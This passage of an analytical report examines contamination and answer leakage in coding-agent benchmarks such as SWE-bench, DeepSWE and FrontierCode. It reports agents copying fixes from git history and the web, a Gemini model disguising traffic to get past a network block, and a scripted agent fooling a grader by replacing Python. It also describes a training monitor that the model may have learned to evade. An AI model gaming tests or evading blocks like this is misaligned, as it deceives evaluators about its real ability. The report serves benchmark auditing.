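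If two patches are of equal length, a value of 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of their lines, which is more than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer for the agents and developers. Some overlap is expected, since refactoring often moves existing code. For tests that agents wrote themselves, the average was only 0.08 to 0.11. These figures make wholesale copying unlikely, but an average can hide a few copied patches. The method also works poorly for Verified, where a correct fix is often so short that independent solutions are identical.

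Anthropic uses a more selective check on its own models. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by ddxgz, the company said the model kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when tasks that showed signs of memorisation were excluded. That lead was 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro before any exclusions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. ddxgz objects that Anthropic did not name the tasks or publish the score without them.

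Anthropic gave more detail in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An online summary of the card's SWE-bench results describes the procedure. A Claude model reads each patch and estimates the probability that it was memorised. It looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program searches for comments copied word for word. If a task is flagged for any model, Anthropic removes it from every model's score.

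With a cut-off of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The summary does not give the exact scores after exclusion, but even if Mythos Preview had solved every excluded task, removing 15% of Verified would lower its score only from 93.9% to (93.9 − 15) ÷ 85, or 92.8%.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview, all tasks | Opus 4.6, all tasks | Lead | Smallest lead after exclusion | Lowest possible Mythos Preview score after exclusion |
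|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 | 92.8% |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 | 73.9% |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 85.1% |

SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of about 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

The screen finds copying that is visible in the patch. It would probably miss cases where a model memorized the idea of a fix but wrote different code, or memorized only which file to open. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Anthropic also wrote 100 altered questions for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and that models did slightly better on them than on the originals. Anthropic did not make altered versions of the SWE-bench tasks, which would have tested for memorization that leaves no copied text.

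### Does recall raise scores?

The clearest example of recall helping an agent is django-14725. The task is to add a way to stop certain web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't mention. In the part of GPT-5.2's reasoning that OpenAI published, the model refers to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decides to implement it. Django did add the option in version 4.1, which is later than the code the agent was working on.

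GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the gold patch or the benchmark. Such knowledge would help an ordinary user, but in the benchmark it supplied a detail that the issue had left out. Recall should therefore matter most on tasks with unfair tests, where even a good programmer would have to guess.

OpenAI counts GPT-5.2's success on 31 almost impossible tasks as a sign of contamination. But it published the model's reasoning for only one of them, so it is unclear how many of the other 30 solutions also depended on recall.

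A simple calculation extends the argument to other models. Suppose that nobody could solve the roughly 82 faulty tasks from OpenAI's audit of Verified with only the issue and the repository. The highest possible score without outside knowledge would then be:

`(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%`

When OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, below this ceiling. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% two months later. That is 438 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 20 of the faulty ones. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least about 51. The real numbers could be higher, since these minimums assume that the models solved every sound task.

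Something other than recall could explain these scores. Even o3 may have solved some of the faulty tasks in a few of its 64 runs, and agents can pass some unfair tests by making the same choices as the developers. The ceiling also depends on how strictly the reviewers judge. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 Verified tasks, which would put the ceiling at 76.6%, and several models had scored higher than that by early 2026.

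The calculation is even rougher for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's two reviews found 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks broken, which suggests a maximum score between 66% and 73%. But those figures include tasks whose tests are too lenient, which makes them easier to pass. If tasks with this as their main fault are not counted as broken, the maximum rises to 75% or 77%. Any faulty tasks among the 445 that neither review covered would lower it again. The best models score about 80%, only slightly above this uncertain limit.

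Anthropic's screen is the main evidence that recall explains little of the recent progress, but it compares two models that may both have seen much of the same material. If recall had raised both scores by 10 points, the gap between them would not have changed. According to the summary of the system card, the older models' scores fell as Anthropic readmitted suspicious tasks, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were therefore harder than the rest for the older models but not for Mythos Preview, which suggests that it may have remembered some of the solutions.

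Scale AI's repair of SWE-bench Pro is better evidence against widespread recall, at least for one model. Claude Opus 5 failed about 152 tasks before the repair and 4 after it. Even if it had failed all 89 tasks that Scale AI removed, it now solves at least 59 that it used to fail. Broken test environments caused some of those failures, and no patch could have passed in them. In the other tasks, the instructions left out or contradicted something that the tests required. A model that remembered the gold patch would still have passed those tasks, because the developers wrote the tests to fit that patch.

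## Answers found while the agent is running

A model that does not remember a published fix may still find it during the test if the agent can search files or visit websites. Unlike training contamination, this run-time leakage can affect any model, even one trained before the bug appeared.

### Where an agent can find the fix

- **In the repository's history.** Git, the program that keeps a project's history, stores each change as a separate record called a commit. Even when a task's files are in their state before the fix, later commits can remain in the repository, including the one with the gold patch. The agent can read them without internet access.
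- **On the public web.** GitHub hosts the merged pull request, and later releases of the project contain the fixed code. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found OpenAI's o3 reading newer code on GitHub and installing newer releases to read their source.
- **In copies of the benchmark.** Some websites carry the tasks together with the gold patches and hidden tests. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an agent that found such a page. Another agent obtained the hidden tests and copied the error message they expected into its patch.

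An agent can also learn from its environment that a fix exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy of jq on its system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. According to Jain, the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

### The 2025 leak in SWE-bench Verified

Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page in 2025 that agents working on Verified could read later commits. In one task from the testing tool pytest, an agent noted that later versions had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

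Members of the SWE-bench team replied that this was an ordinary bug. Their code for removing later history from the task environments had missed some of it. They believed the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mainly by recent models, and one of them suggested these models might have picked up the habit in training. Critics pointed out that the team had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

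CAISI's search of its own logs, published in late 2025, suggests that such lookups were rare at the time. CAISI examined one run by each of five models on each of 498 Verified tasks. In two of these runs, o3 solved the task after reading newer code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits, but CAISI found no case of it seeing the fix. CAISI therefore estimated that at least 0.1% of the runs had succeeded through leakage. The true share could be higher, because CAISI's search tool can miss cases.

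SWE-bench repaired its environments and cleaned them further in early 2026, but other benchmarks still had similar problems. The AI company Poolside wrote in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used leaked answers through the history or web search.

### The same leak in SWE-bench Pro

The task environments of SWE-bench Pro also contained the full history. Dan and colleagues cite reports of this leak posted on the benchmark's GitHub page in 2025 and 2026.

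In May 2026, Datacurve measured the effect of giving agents access to the repository's history, using the same sample of 30 tasks it had used to check the grader. According to VentureBeat, a language model reviewed about 90 runs per model and flagged more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 for copying the fix from the history. The flagged runs accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The reviewer flagged about 1% of runs by Gemini models and none by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

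The sample is small, so 12% is only about 11 runs per model. Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, a talk on behalf of Datacurve, presents the 25% and 18% as how often the models tried to recover a fix. VentureBeat describes them as shares of passes, which fits the 12% figure better.

The difference between Claude and GPT models did not last. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review passing runs from several generations of models. They confirmed a violation only if the trajectory showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the bypass affected or was meant to affect its grade. For the models with the highest violation rates, most violations involved reading the history. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro, where they counted a task if any passing attempt at it contained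 a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The falls for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may reflect a change in the models' behaviour. They could also be due to stricter environments, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the history and the internet.

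### Cursor's audit

Jain's study for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is the most detailed attempt to measure how much looking up answers during a run raises scores. In mid-2026, Cursor had an AI agent review 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing agent saw the problem and the full trajectory, but not whether the patch had passed.

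In 57% of the trajectories, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

Cursor then reran the models in a restricted environment. It replaced the history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked internet access, except to approved package registries, which host software libraries for programmers to install. The table includes results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which Cursor tested in the same way.

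| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary environment | Restricted environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
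| Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop on Pro. Jain writes that Cursor therefore does not treat the model's ordinary Pro score as reliable.

Some features of the study may have exaggerated the problem. Cursor used copies of the task environments made before SWE-bench fixed the history leak. Newer copies would prevent lookups in the history, but most lookups used the web, which the fix does not affect. Agents also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

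Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. The poor result for Composer 2.5 makes it less likely that this interest shaped the findings. Jain gives no error rate for the AI reviewer, so the 63% is less certain than the drop in scores.

### How many tasks would the agents have solved anyway?

The 63% is a share of Opus 4.8's successful runs. Since it passed 87.1% of the tasks, the share of all tasks that it solved by retrieving the fix was:

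`0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9%`

If Opus 4.8 could have solved none of these tasks by itself, its score in the restricted environment would have fallen by 54.9 points, to about 32%. It fell by only 14.1 points, about a quarter of that, so the model would probably have solved about three quarters of these tasks without the answer.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The restricted environment also blocked documentation and other legitimate help, which may have caused some of the failures. But package registries carry newer releases of many libraries, so agents may still have found a few fixes there, as o3 did in CAISI's tests.

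Scale AI checked for this more directly while repairing SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

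Luo and colleagues got similar results, although they compared different models. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had a violation, and had a violation itself on at most four of those 24. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer of the compared tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it apparently solved most of Sol's 71 without looking up the answer.

A model may be able to solve even the tasks it fails without the answer. Some of Opus 4.8's 14 points probably came from tasks with unfair tests, which a copied gold patch passes automatically. Claude Opus 5's near-perfect score on the repaired benchmark, without web access, supports this.

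Cursor's 14-point difference can't be subtracted from other published scores either. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which is lower than the 73.0% the model scored in Cursor's restricted environment. Anthropic's set-up may already have prevented most lookups, or it may have differed in some other way.

The findings for Opus 4.6 show how much the set-up matters. Datacurve attributed a quarter of the model's passes to copying from the history, but Cursor's restrictions lowered the model's score by less than a point. Either the model could solve nearly all of those tasks without copying, or it searched the history less often in Cursor's tests.

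### Misconduct or a faulty environment?

Datacurve labels these runs "CHEATED" but acknowledges that the benchmark makes the behaviour possible by leaving the fix in the environment. A programmer fixing a bug in an open-source library would sensibly check whether a newer release had already fixed it. On this view, the agent was being resourceful, and the fault lies with the people who built the test.

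When CAISI judges whether a score is valid, it counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood or broke a rule. Either way, the score is misleading and puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage.

How much an agent relies on found answers depends on the model as well as the environment. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had the same opportunities to find answers, but only Opus 4.8's score depended much on doing so. Some agents have also tried to get around explicit barriers. In one of Scale AI's runs with the internet blocked, a Gemini model disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the server that runs the model. The block held, but the attempt is harder to defend as ordinary research than reading a public web page.

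Training may encourage such behaviour, because developers often reward coding models for patches that pass tests, and a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba reports removing later history from its training tasks and switching off the internet where a task did not need it. Its model still retrieved solution material in 4.3% of runs, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs.

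The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original pull request. The team compared this model's results on Verified, Multilingual and Pro with those of a model trained without the monitor.

| Average of the three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passes that the monitor flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
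| Passes without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model has a lower total score but solves far more tasks without a flagged shortcut. A company that looked only at the total would choose the wrong model. But the Qwen team used monitoring both to train the model and to measure the result, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses.

### Closing the leaks, and what it costs

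Evaluators now isolate the agent to different degrees. Epoch AI blocks the network and removes all history from after the issue, but the agent can still read older commits. Cursor's restricted environment removes the older history too, but allows access to package registries. In Scale AI's repaired SWE-bench Pro, the agent can reach only the server that runs the model.

Scale AI also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Its earlier grader ran in the same environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that this was unsafe by writing a scripted agent that replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The agent fixed nothing, but the grader marked the task as solved.

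People repairing a task can easily close one route to the answer and overlook another. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a repair removed the fix from the history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The repair seemed to work because the original lookup now failed, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. They removed it, ran the task again and found no further access. They recommend testing every repair with new attempts as well as repeating the known exploit.

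Benchmarks built from private code can leak answers in the same ways. The company Superconductor built a benchmark from its own code, and Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents recovered solutions from the code's history and pull requests.

Because isolation can fail, evaluators also audit trajectories. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it used language models to search them and had people confirm the successful cases of cheating, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Publishing trajectories also helps, and CAISI notes that SWE-bench's public records let outsiders assess the effect of the 2025 leak.

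Such audits involve judgement. Two researchers on Luo's team independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, violations and other undeserved passes, and agreed on 31. The automated reviewers reached the same verdict on all 31, but that does not show how well they handle cases on which people disagree.

Some evaluators now publish the results of these audits alongside the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives zero to any attempt that would have passed but broke the rules, and reports how often this happens for each agent. For its version of Cognition's FrontierCode, it uses both fixed rules and a language model to detect forbidden access to solutions.

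Isolation makes the test less like ordinary work, in which programmers read documentation, install libraries and use old commits to see why code was written a certain way. CAISI had originally allowed internet access so agents could install the software their tasks needed. In Scale AI's isolated environment, some agents that could not download a library made a fake one, and their patches failed in the fresh copy.

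An agent on an isolated benchmark also cannot earn credit for finding that a newer release already fixes the user's bug, although this may be the quickest way to help. Jain therefore recommends that evaluators decide which skill they want to measure, set the agent's access to match, and report that access with the score.

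## Benchmarks built from new, private or specially written tasks

An agent without internet access can't look up a fix, but the model may still reproduce one from its training data, and the tests may still be unfair. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid these problems by changing where the tasks come from or how patches are graded.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model's training data cannot include a fix that developers wrote after its training ended. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, therefore keep adding recent GitHub issues. Both start from merged pull requests that close an issue and come with tests, much as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench.

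The hard part of collecting such tasks is getting each version of each project to run. Nebius's benchmark and SWE-bench-Live both use a language model for this, which reads the installation files, proposes commands and revises them when they fail. Nebius collected more than 21,000 Python tasks this way, many of them useful mainly for training, and draws its benchmark from the recent ones. Nebius flags a result if the model was released after the tasks. SWE-bench-Live began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues from 2024 or later, with monthly updates planned.

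In the first SWE-bench-Live tests, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. OpenHands' own developers had reached 60.6% on Verified with the same model, so these tests did not use the strongest set-up. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, but the new tasks also come from many more projects.

Each batch of new tasks loses its value as soon as a company trains a model on later data. The replacement batch may be easier or harder, so scores from different months are not strictly comparable. Batches can also be small. The September 2025 batch of SWE-rebench that Prathifkumar and colleagues used had 50 tasks, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. Automatically collected tasks also lack the close human review that Verified received.

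### Copyleft and private code

Scale AI tried to find code that companies would not have trained on. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other projects with copyleft licences | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
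| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Code bought from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence. Deng and colleagues expected this condition to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. The deterrent is only legal, since the code is as easy to download as Django's. The licence also doesn't stop an agent from visiting the project's GitHub page during a test, as Cursor's audit showed.

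The tasks use Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues excluded every task whose patch was under 10 lines. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines changed.

Scale AI rewrote the issues and added requirements and function names, which can be very specific. One task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing details from Google Books. The requirements list the files to change, the exact web address to use and the conditions for querying Google Books.

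GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the rewritten issue. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions.

The budget mattered nearly as much. Deng and colleagues ran some models twice on the public part, both times with a limit of 50 turns, but capped the cost at $2 in only one of the runs.

| Model | Public, $2 cap | Public, main results | Commercial |
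|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 23.3% | not given | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | not given | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | not given | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | not given | 3.6% |

All the models did worse on commercial code than on public code, but the size of the gap depends on which public score is the right comparison. If the commercial runs had the $2 cap, GPT-5 at high effort lost about 10 points and Opus 4.1 about 5. If they did not, GPT-5 lost 26 points and Sonnet 4 lost 34. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. Familiarity with the public projects could also have contributed, and the two effects cannot be separated using these scores.

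The projects in the held-out part are also public, so a model may have seen their code. But developers do not know which 858 changes Scale AI chose, so they cannot tune a model to those tasks. A much higher score on the public part than on the held-out part would suggest that the developers had tuned the model to the published tasks.

A newer benchmark, described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), consists entirely of private company code. Specific Labs licensed the codebases from their owners, and the tasks include calculating taxes and migrating customers. The best of eight combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. But the benchmark has only ten tasks. Each combination attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs in total, and repeating a task doesn't measure how the agent would do on a different one.

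### Tasks that never had a public fix

Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks use code from 91 active open-source repositories in five languages. Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no pull request or later release should contain them. The agent has no internet access.

The tasks are large, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines according to Datacurve. Datacurve contrasts this with the "single-file changes" of SWE-bench Pro, but Deng and colleagues report that SWE-bench Pro's changes span 4.1 files on average.

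Each DeepSWE task has its own hand-written test program, which checks what the software does and should accept any internal names or structure. This avoids the main weakness of tests taken from a pull request. The approach still depends on a clear prompt, and *TestJack* found that some of DeepSWE's prompts leave out a requirement.

At launch, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* contrasted this gap with the narrow range of scores on SWE-bench Pro.

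Within days, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, applied each task's reference solution and ran the task's tests, which the solution should pass. All 113 solutions failed. Kim suspected the set-up rather than the tasks, and found that a Docker component was missing. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed and four still failed, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software that the task depends on. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

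Datacurve published a revision in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company removed unreliable tests from some tasks and fixed "dependency drift", in which a newer version of other software changes a test's result. These are two of the three causes Kim suggested, so the revision may have repaired the four tasks. Datacurve also began grading patches in a fresh environment. It searched the original projects for code similar to its solutions and found none.

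The revision changed most scores by only a few points. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at its highest effort setting and rose from 48% to 54% at medium effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the most, rising from 28% to 37%.

DeepSWE's protection against contamination may not last, because the files Shi's company offers for download include the reference solutions. The agent does not see them during a test, but an AI company could collect them when gathering training data for its next model.

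*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) avoids this by publishing only 24 of its 100 specially written tasks. Practising engineers wrote the tasks, which come from 87 projects in 11 languages. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also wrote control patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate tricks. The grader had to classify each patch correctly before release, which tests it for both false passes and false fails.

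Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The grader gives partial credit, so these scores are not resolve rates. Pigott also chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, which lowers those models' scores. The results therefore do not show what share of ordinary engineering work the models can do.

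### Grading beyond fixed tests

A fixed test can only call functions whose names its author knows in advance. A benchmark can put those names in the instructions, but the agent then has less to work out. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) illustrates this with the Open Library task, for which the SWE-bench Pro instructions run to 6,008 characters and mention about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI's version is a 639-character chat message that mentions none.

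Snorkel AI grades such open requests with a validation agent, a second AI system that reads the submitted patch and writes tests to fit it. For each task, experts prepare a recipe that describes the behaviour to test. If one agent calls its new function `fetch_google_book` and another calls it `lookup_isbn`, for example, the validation agent can test both.

To count as what Snorkel AI calls a "tasteful solve", a patch must pass these tests and a set of fixed checks, score more than half on a list of quality criteria, avoid excessive code, and reach minimum ratings for following the project's habits and for taste. Claude Opus 4.8 produced tasteful solves on 24.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 16.0%. A low score could mean that the code does not work or that it works but is clumsy. Two agents may also face different tests on the same task, so part of the difference between their scores could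 come from the validation agent.

Scale AI's SWE Atlas includes work that ordinary tests cannot grade well. The agent answers questions about a codebase in 124 of the 284 tasks, writes new tests in 90 and refactors code in 70. Raghavendra and colleagues had engineers write a rubric for each task, and a language model marks each item yes or no. The agent must satisfy every item labelled essential. Three experts reviewed each task, and the researchers deleted any rubric item that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

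For the test-writing tasks, the grader also runs the agent's tests twice, once on the working code and once after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second.

The rubrics change the results most for refactoring. Every model would pass 60% to 80% of those tasks if only the tests counted, but the best score with the rubrics is 48.6%. Agents often leave the old code beside the new. No test detects this because the program behaves the same.

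A question about SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, shows how strict this grading can be. The agent had to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user, and demonstrate three things by running the program. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address and showed replies going to the wrong person. It never tried an address that matched no contact, so it failed the task.

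FrontierCode, from Devin's maker Cognition, extends this kind of grading to whole code changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its first 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious quality criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

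FrontierCode's grader adds three checks to ordinary tests and rubrics:

- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes before the fix cannot have detected the bug.
- It checks that the patch stays within limits on which files it changes and how much.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names and structure of the agent's patch, much as Snorkel AI's validation agent does.

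One task is to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the patch fails a blocker because if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line would go to the new place and the rest would still go to the error output.

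Lu and colleagues claim that their benchmark has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same announcement they describe the 81% as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so the public cannot check either version.

### Current scores and commercial interests

The companies behind these benchmarks have a commercial interest in the results. According to AI Engineer (2026), which hosted Shi's talk, Datacurve builds training data for coding models and uses DeepSWE partly to measure whether such data works. Scale AI and Snorkel AI also sell data to AI developers. Cognition sells Devin and trains models that compete on its own benchmark.

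| Benchmark | Builder | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, original public part | Scale AI | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, run by Datacurve | Datacurve | 74.1%, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, reported by a model's developer | Datacurve | 79.0%, Meta's Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Snorkel AI | 24.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 |
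| SWE Atlas | Scale AI | 43.5%, GPT-5.4 | May 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |

The two DeepSWE scores come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a compilation that lists who ran each test. Not all developers use Datacurve's scaffold, so the 79.0% and the 74.1% may not be comparable. The wide spread of DeepSWE scores at launch has also narrowed among the leading models. In a table from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), six of the seven models score between 67.4% and 74.1%.

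That announcement also illustrates the conflict of interest. In September 2026, Cognition advertised that its model SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper. Seven weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported a score of only 23.9% for SWE-2, sixth of eight models. Cognition probably would not have published that result if it only wanted to make its own model look good.

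Independent testing also helps. Artificial Analysis runs its own 132-task version of FrontierCode 2.0 and uses it, along with the SWE Atlas questions, in its index of coding agents. But outsiders cannot publicly check private tasks the way Kim checked DeepSWE. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would report what reviewers found when they examined the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests depend on, and whether agents could have got hold of the solutions. Where a more reliable subset of the tasks exists, each agent would also get a separate score on it. A company can publish most of that without releasing the tasks.

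### Does a lower score prove contamination?

When SWE-bench Pro appeared in 2025, models that scored about 70% on Verified scored about 23% on its public part. The two scores alone are not enough to explain the drop, because the benchmarks differ in many ways. Deng and colleagues interpreted it as a gap between the models' abilities and the demands of real work. Another common interpretation is that the models had memorised Verified and that the lower score reflects their true ability.

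The gap between GPT-5's scores on Verified and Pro depends partly on the settings used for Pro. GPT-5 solved 69.0% of Verified in Vals AI's tests. On Pro, it solved 23.3% at medium reasoning effort with a $2 cap, a gap of 46 points. At high effort in the main results, it solved 41.8%, which reduces the gap to 27 points.

**Task size.** GPT-5 solved only 26% of the Verified tasks estimated to take one to four hours. The gold patches for these tasks average about half the length of those in Pro. The tasks are as old and as public as the rest of Verified, yet GPT-5's score on them is close to its first scores on Pro. There are only 42 such tasks, so its true rate could be from about 15% to 41%, and long patches may be harder to memorise than short ones. Still, a fall from 69% to around 25% can occur within a single benchmark when the tasks get harder.

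**Programming language.** Verified contains only Python tasks. On Pro, Deng and colleagues found that most models did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript, where some solved almost no tasks. Language probably has only a modest effect on the strongest models, because their Python scores were not far above their overall scores.

The faulty tasks that OpenAI and Scale AI found also lowered scores on SWE-bench Pro. After Scale AI repaired the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved a larger share of Pro than of Verified. GPT-5 might still score lower on Pro than on Verified, because many of the tasks it failed were probably too hard for it.

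Scores on FrontierCode fell when Cognition made the benchmark harder. For version 2.0, it added 43% more blockers and chose tasks whose reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
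| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Memorisation probably does not explain most of these drops, since Cognition has kept its tasks private. It remains possible because some tasks are based on public pull requests. The reference solution differs from the public one in 80% of the new tasks, compared with 60% in version 1.0, so a remembered patch would help less often.

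There is direct evidence that contamination affects Verified scores, but the size of the drop is not a measure of it. Experiments by Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of the drop contamination explains. GPT-5.4 mini scored 29.5 points lower on tasks newer than the model than on Verified. Disguising the Verified repositories lowered its score by 11.2 points, a little over a third as much. Some memory may have survived the disguise, but harder tasks could explain much of the remaining gap.

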